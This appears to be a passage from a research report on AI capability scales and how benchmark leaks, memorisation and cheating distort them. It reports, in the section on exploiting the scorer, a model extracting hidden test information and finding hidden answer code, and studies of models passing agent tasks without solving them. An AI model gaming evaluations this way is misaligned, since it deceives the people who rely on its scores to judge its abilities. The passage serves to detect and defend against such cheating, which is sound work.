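With the slope used earlier for an imaginary system, an increase of three units equals five doublings of human time, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. By then the concentrated suite would be nearly twice as imprecise as the spread one, and after another year and a half it would be five times as imprecise. Designers who build for this year's best systems usually produce concentrated suites, because they choose tasks that separate those systems.

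Adaptive selection saves money, but it cannot measure a system precisely once the system passes nearly every available task. If a system passes even the hardest tasks 95% of the time, the ten best choices give a standard error of about 1.5, compared with 0.6 for ten tasks at a 50% pass rate. The savings could still help if evaluators spent them on the right tasks. For example, METR could pay to time humans mainly on tasks that current systems sometimes fail, where errors in the human time matter most.

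Raising the success threshold shortens the measured horizon but may not make a suite more useful. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, far below the 16-hour limit. But if all systems share one slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so reporting it adds no information. METR found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better than any alternative it tried. If slopes differ, the 80% horizon measures something new, but choosing a different reasonable curve can double it. Measuring a 99% horizon would take far more tasks than METR has.

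A more promising version raises the pass mark within each task. On four RE-Bench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Solvers can keep improving their results on these problems, so METR could keep the problems and raise the mark, at least until systems approached the best possible result. METR would avoid designing new problems, but it would still have to find out how long people need to reach the new mark.

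METR's staff also mention using AI to judge how hard a task is, which would avoid the need to time humans. The tenfold disagreements between language models in the WeirdML study suggest that such judges need careful calibration. Calibrating them at the top of the scale requires human times for long tasks, and those are missing.

### Visible and silent failures

Percentage scores fail visibly, because they stop rising. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a system can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and Lee notes that the best systems since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Hierarchical complexity would also fail visibly, because evaluators would have no tasks to set at the next order.

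Only some of the time horizon's failures are visible. An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is a clear warning, although a reader who looks only at the central estimate will miss it. Errors in the human times are harder to see, because METR's intervals treat every recorded time as exact and do not widen when guesses replace measured times. A suite with many long tasks could have narrow intervals and still produce horizons that are consistently too long, if nobody had done those tasks and the guessed times were too high.

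Scales based on item response theory can completely hide a ceiling. If a system passes every task, its best-fitting ability is infinite, like the difficulty of an unsolved task, but a prior makes the estimate finite, so it looks like any other score. The ECI's intervals show some of this uncertainty, but they assume that the formula is right and that old and new benchmarks measure the same ability. If new benchmarks gradually shifted from general reasoning to coding, the score would keep rising while its meaning changed, with no visible break. An ability of 7.2 on a demand scale is just as easy to misread, because the number doesn't show that the questions stopped at level 5.

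Evaluators could expose most of these failures by publishing a count beside each score. For a time horizon, they would report how many tasks the system sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and how many of those had measured human times. For the ECI, they would report the number of benchmarks on which the system scored between 10% and 90%. For a demand profile, they would report the number of questions at or above the reported level. If an ability of 7.2 had a count of zero, readers would know to give it little weight because the test had no questions that hard.

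## How leaked tasks and cheating distort each scale

A count of the hard tasks a system passed means little if the system did not really solve them. It may have memorised the answers, trained on tasks very similar to those in the test, or exploited a weakness in the scorer.

### Memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source programs, and the fixes for these bugs are public. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 system did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests required a function with a specific name, but the instructions never mentioned that name.

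Those 82 or so tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that was not in the instructions, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the program. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 passes add 6.2 percentage points to the score, though GPT-5.2 may not have memorized all of those answers.

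OpenAI then had GPT-5 question language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It published examples of memorisation but not the overall rate, so nobody can correct past scores for memorisation.

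*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives some idea of how much leaked tasks can raise scores. A small language model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples.

### Training on near-copies

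A system can also benefit from training on the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use to remove test questions from training data, all combined, removed only 11% of the CodeForces near-copies and less than 1% of those for MBPP.

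To measure the effect, they took MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and added near-copies of half its questions to the training data of three language models. Each question had four near-copies among 10,000 examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. Accuracy on the other half, which had no near-copies in the added data, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without any near-copies. Deleting the questions with near-copies from a test would therefore not remove the whole effect.

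It is not always clear whether such a gain is a distortion. After a separate round of training on MuSR near-copies, Olmo 3 did no better on a different set of mystery puzzles, which suggests it had learned something narrow. But it scored close to chance on those puzzles, so a small improvement might not have shown. Training on near-copies of MBPP problems raised its score on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. Evaluators need to know whether a gain carries over to work unlike the test, and they can't tell that from the test score alone.

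### Exploiting the scorer

Cheating during the test can distort a score even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the system used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts:

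| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate.

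Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. A system is probably more likely to cheat on tasks it cannot solve, so discarding the cheating attempts would remove mostly failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

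Many scorers are easy to fool. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that leading models could pass about 16% of the tasks in five agent benchmarks without solving them. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official scorers of several benchmarks with deliberately wrong solutions and with unusual but correct ones. On 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the scorer accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Such errors can make a system look better or worse than it is.

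### The size of the error

Suppose a system with an ability of 0 attempts tasks of difficulty 2. By the Rasch formula, it should pass about 12% of them. If a fifth of the tasks have leaked and the system always passes those, its pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30%. An evaluator who does not know about the leak would calculate:

inferred ability = 2 + ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.1

At the slope used earlier for an imaginary system, 0.6 log-odds per doubling of human time, this adds nearly two doublings to the measured horizon. A two-hour horizon would look like one of more than seven hours.

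The same leak does more damage on harder tasks:

| Task difficulty | Pass rate without leak | Pass rate with a fifth leaked | Inferred ability | Extra doublings of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2% | 21% | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Mixing in easier tasks gives little protection against leaks. If a suite had equal numbers of tasks at all four difficulties and a fifth of each had leaked, the inferred ability would still be about 1.0.

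METR's suite has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the relevant range for the best systems of 2025, so three tasks make up about a fifth of the evidence for those systems. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and *how to game the metr plot* warns that a developer could inflate its system's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

### The same leak on each scale

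On scales that fix task labels in advance, a leak cannot change the labels, so it raises the system's measured ability instead.

On the hierarchical complexity scale, the effect of a leak depends on the rule for passing an order. If one completed task is enough, a single leaked order 12 task puts the system at order 12. If the evaluator requires a 95% success rate, a system that passes 30% of order 12 tasks because of a leak stays at its previous order. Because the scale has few levels, a leak either has no effect or moves the system up by at least one order.

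On a demand scale, leaked level 5 questions raise the pass rate at level 5 and shift the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The atypicality ratings help a little, because they identify questions that resemble many others on the internet. But a highly original question still gets a high atypicality rating after its answer has leaked. On a human-time scale, leaked long tasks lengthen the horizon, as in the calculation above.

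Item response theory (IRT) estimates task difficulty and ability together, so the result depends on which systems saw the tasks:

| Who saw the leaked tasks | Effect on difficulty | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Every system | The leaked tasks look very easy | Little change, because very easy tasks carry little information |
| One system among many | Almost none | That system looks much better than it is |
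| Newer systems only | The leaked tasks look somewhat easier | Newer systems look too strong and older ones too weak |

The last case is the most serious for tracking progress because it makes AI appear to improve faster than it has. It is also likely, since a public task has more time to get into the training data of later systems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less protected against leaked tasks than IRT fitted to individual tasks. It uses average scores on whole benchmarks, so it cannot reclassify a few leaked tasks as easy. If a leak benefits only some systems, the index overestimates their ability.

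### Looking for results that do not fit

IRT predicts each system's chance of passing each task, so evaluators can look for results that differ too much from the predictions. Suppose unleaked tasks show that a system has an ability of 0. On 50 tasks of difficulty 2, it should pass about 6, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If a fifth of the tasks have leaked and the system passes all of those, it will pass about 15 in total, nearly four standard deviations too many. This discrepancy, which statisticians call misfit, does not prove a leak, because unusual training can have the same effect, as may have happened with Claude 3 Opus and chess puzzles.

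Another check is for item drift, a change over time in a task's difficulty relative to other tasks. If a task becomes much easier for new systems while similar tasks do not, it may have leaked. Detecting drift on a single task takes many systems. With 20 unrelated older systems and 20 unrelated newer ones, all with known abilities and a 50% chance of passing, the estimated change in difficulty has a margin of error of about ±1.2 units, or two doublings of human time. METR's suite has had too few systems for such a comparison. Drift would be even harder to detect with small, clustered groups of systems like those Jiang and colleagues simulated.

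Evaluators can also test for differential item functioning, which means that a task is easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. As *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* explains, the cause must be something about the task rather than a difference in ability between the groups. One version of the test fits this formula to each task:

log-odds of success = a + b × ability + c × exposed

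Here "exposed" is 1 for systems that may have seen the task and 0 for the rest. If c is clearly above zero, exposed systems do better than their ability predicts.

The formula needs exposed and unexposed systems of similar ability, which are hard to find. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) described the systematic use of such tests across families of language models as "still nascent". Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried grouping models by whether they were released before or after a benchmark. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no unexposed models. In a larger dataset, the few unexposed models were old and weak, and the estimated effect on one benchmark changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged it.

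They therefore compared each model's results on original questions with its results on paraphrases. A model with the relevant skill should do about equally well on both, whereas one that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase. They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It flagged six of the eight models trained in the standard way on the original questions, and neither of the two trained only on legitimate data. It missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions revealed that leak.

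Xiao and Cheng found that leaked questions had almost no effect on the rankings of 47 publicly released models. Rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations showed an advantage on both paraphrased and newly written questions. The largest advantage was 16 percentage points on the paraphrase test, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on school mathematics.

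This is good evidence that contamination did not determine which of those models ranked highest. It is weaker evidence about progress, because a ranking can stay the same while the gaps within it change, as in Zhu's study of AI prices. The models are also older and were answering short questions, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation from tests like theirs.

Some IRT models estimate a floor for each task, meaning the chance of getting it right by guessing, and evaluators have also used these floors to look for leaks. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, so a floor well above that is suspicious. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues found unusually high floors for a considerable number of the 41,871 questions they analysed. They treated these as a warning sign of contamination but did not confirm that the questions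 had leaked. Some high floors could be estimation errors, since the data covered only 12 language models, and others could come from questions whose wrong options are easy to rule out.

### Private tasks, new tasks and reviewed runs

The simplest defence is to keep tasks private. METR runs its private tasks on openly available models only through providers that do not retain the data. It also uses separate practice tasks to avoid tuning the harness to the main suite. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was shorter when measured on private tasks alone, but METR considers the model's results on the public tasks genuine.

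Public benchmarks can include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the benchmark's files from training data. This works only if developers filter for it and nobody copies the tasks without it. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. It also recommends privately written tasks with trained human graders, which cost more but leave less for a system to memorise or exploit.

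Keeping a benchmark's tasks private does not stop a developer from training on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, to see whether gains carry over. They also recommend using benchmarks that regularly add new tasks or draw them at random from a growing pool.

Evaluators also need to place new tasks on the scale, which is quick if they rate each task's demands but slow if they time people doing it. They can't reuse the old task's difficulty for a new version, because rewording a task can change how hard it is. When researchers paraphrased the questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even models that had not trained on the original questions scored about 21 percentage points lower.

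None of these measures prevents a system from exploiting the scorer, so evaluators also have to examine how it passed. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting detected cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, compared with more than 270 hours otherwise. The review can correct only the cheating it detects. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a system cheats.

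Evaluators can also repair scorers before a test. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, one AI agent looks for ways to pass without solving the task, another corrects the scorer, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. Repeating this process sharply reduced successful cheating but did not eliminate it on every benchmark.

### Which scale best reveals a leak?

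Item response theory is the best scale for revealing a leak that benefits only some systems, provided that evaluators have results for individual tasks and enough systems to compare. It can identify the tasks and systems whose results look wrong. The other scales can also show suspicious patterns, such as a system that passes eight-hour tasks but fails many one-hour ones. But they don't estimate how hard each task is for AI, so it is hard to tell a leaked task from one that was always easier for AI than its label suggests.

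If a task has leaked to every system, IRT instead treats it as easy. Combining IRT with a fixed label can help detect this. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, a task that takes people eight hours but that nearly every system passes would stand out as far easier than its human time predicts. An evaluator could then write a new version, check that people find it equally hard, and run the same systems on it. A leak would be the likely explanation if the systems did much worse on the new version. If they did equally well, the original task was probably easy for AI, or the systems' training had covered that kind of task.

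None of the scales can prevent contamination or cheating, because they are all built from a record of passes and failures. A system that has memorized the answer or tricks the scorer gets the same pass as one that solves the task.
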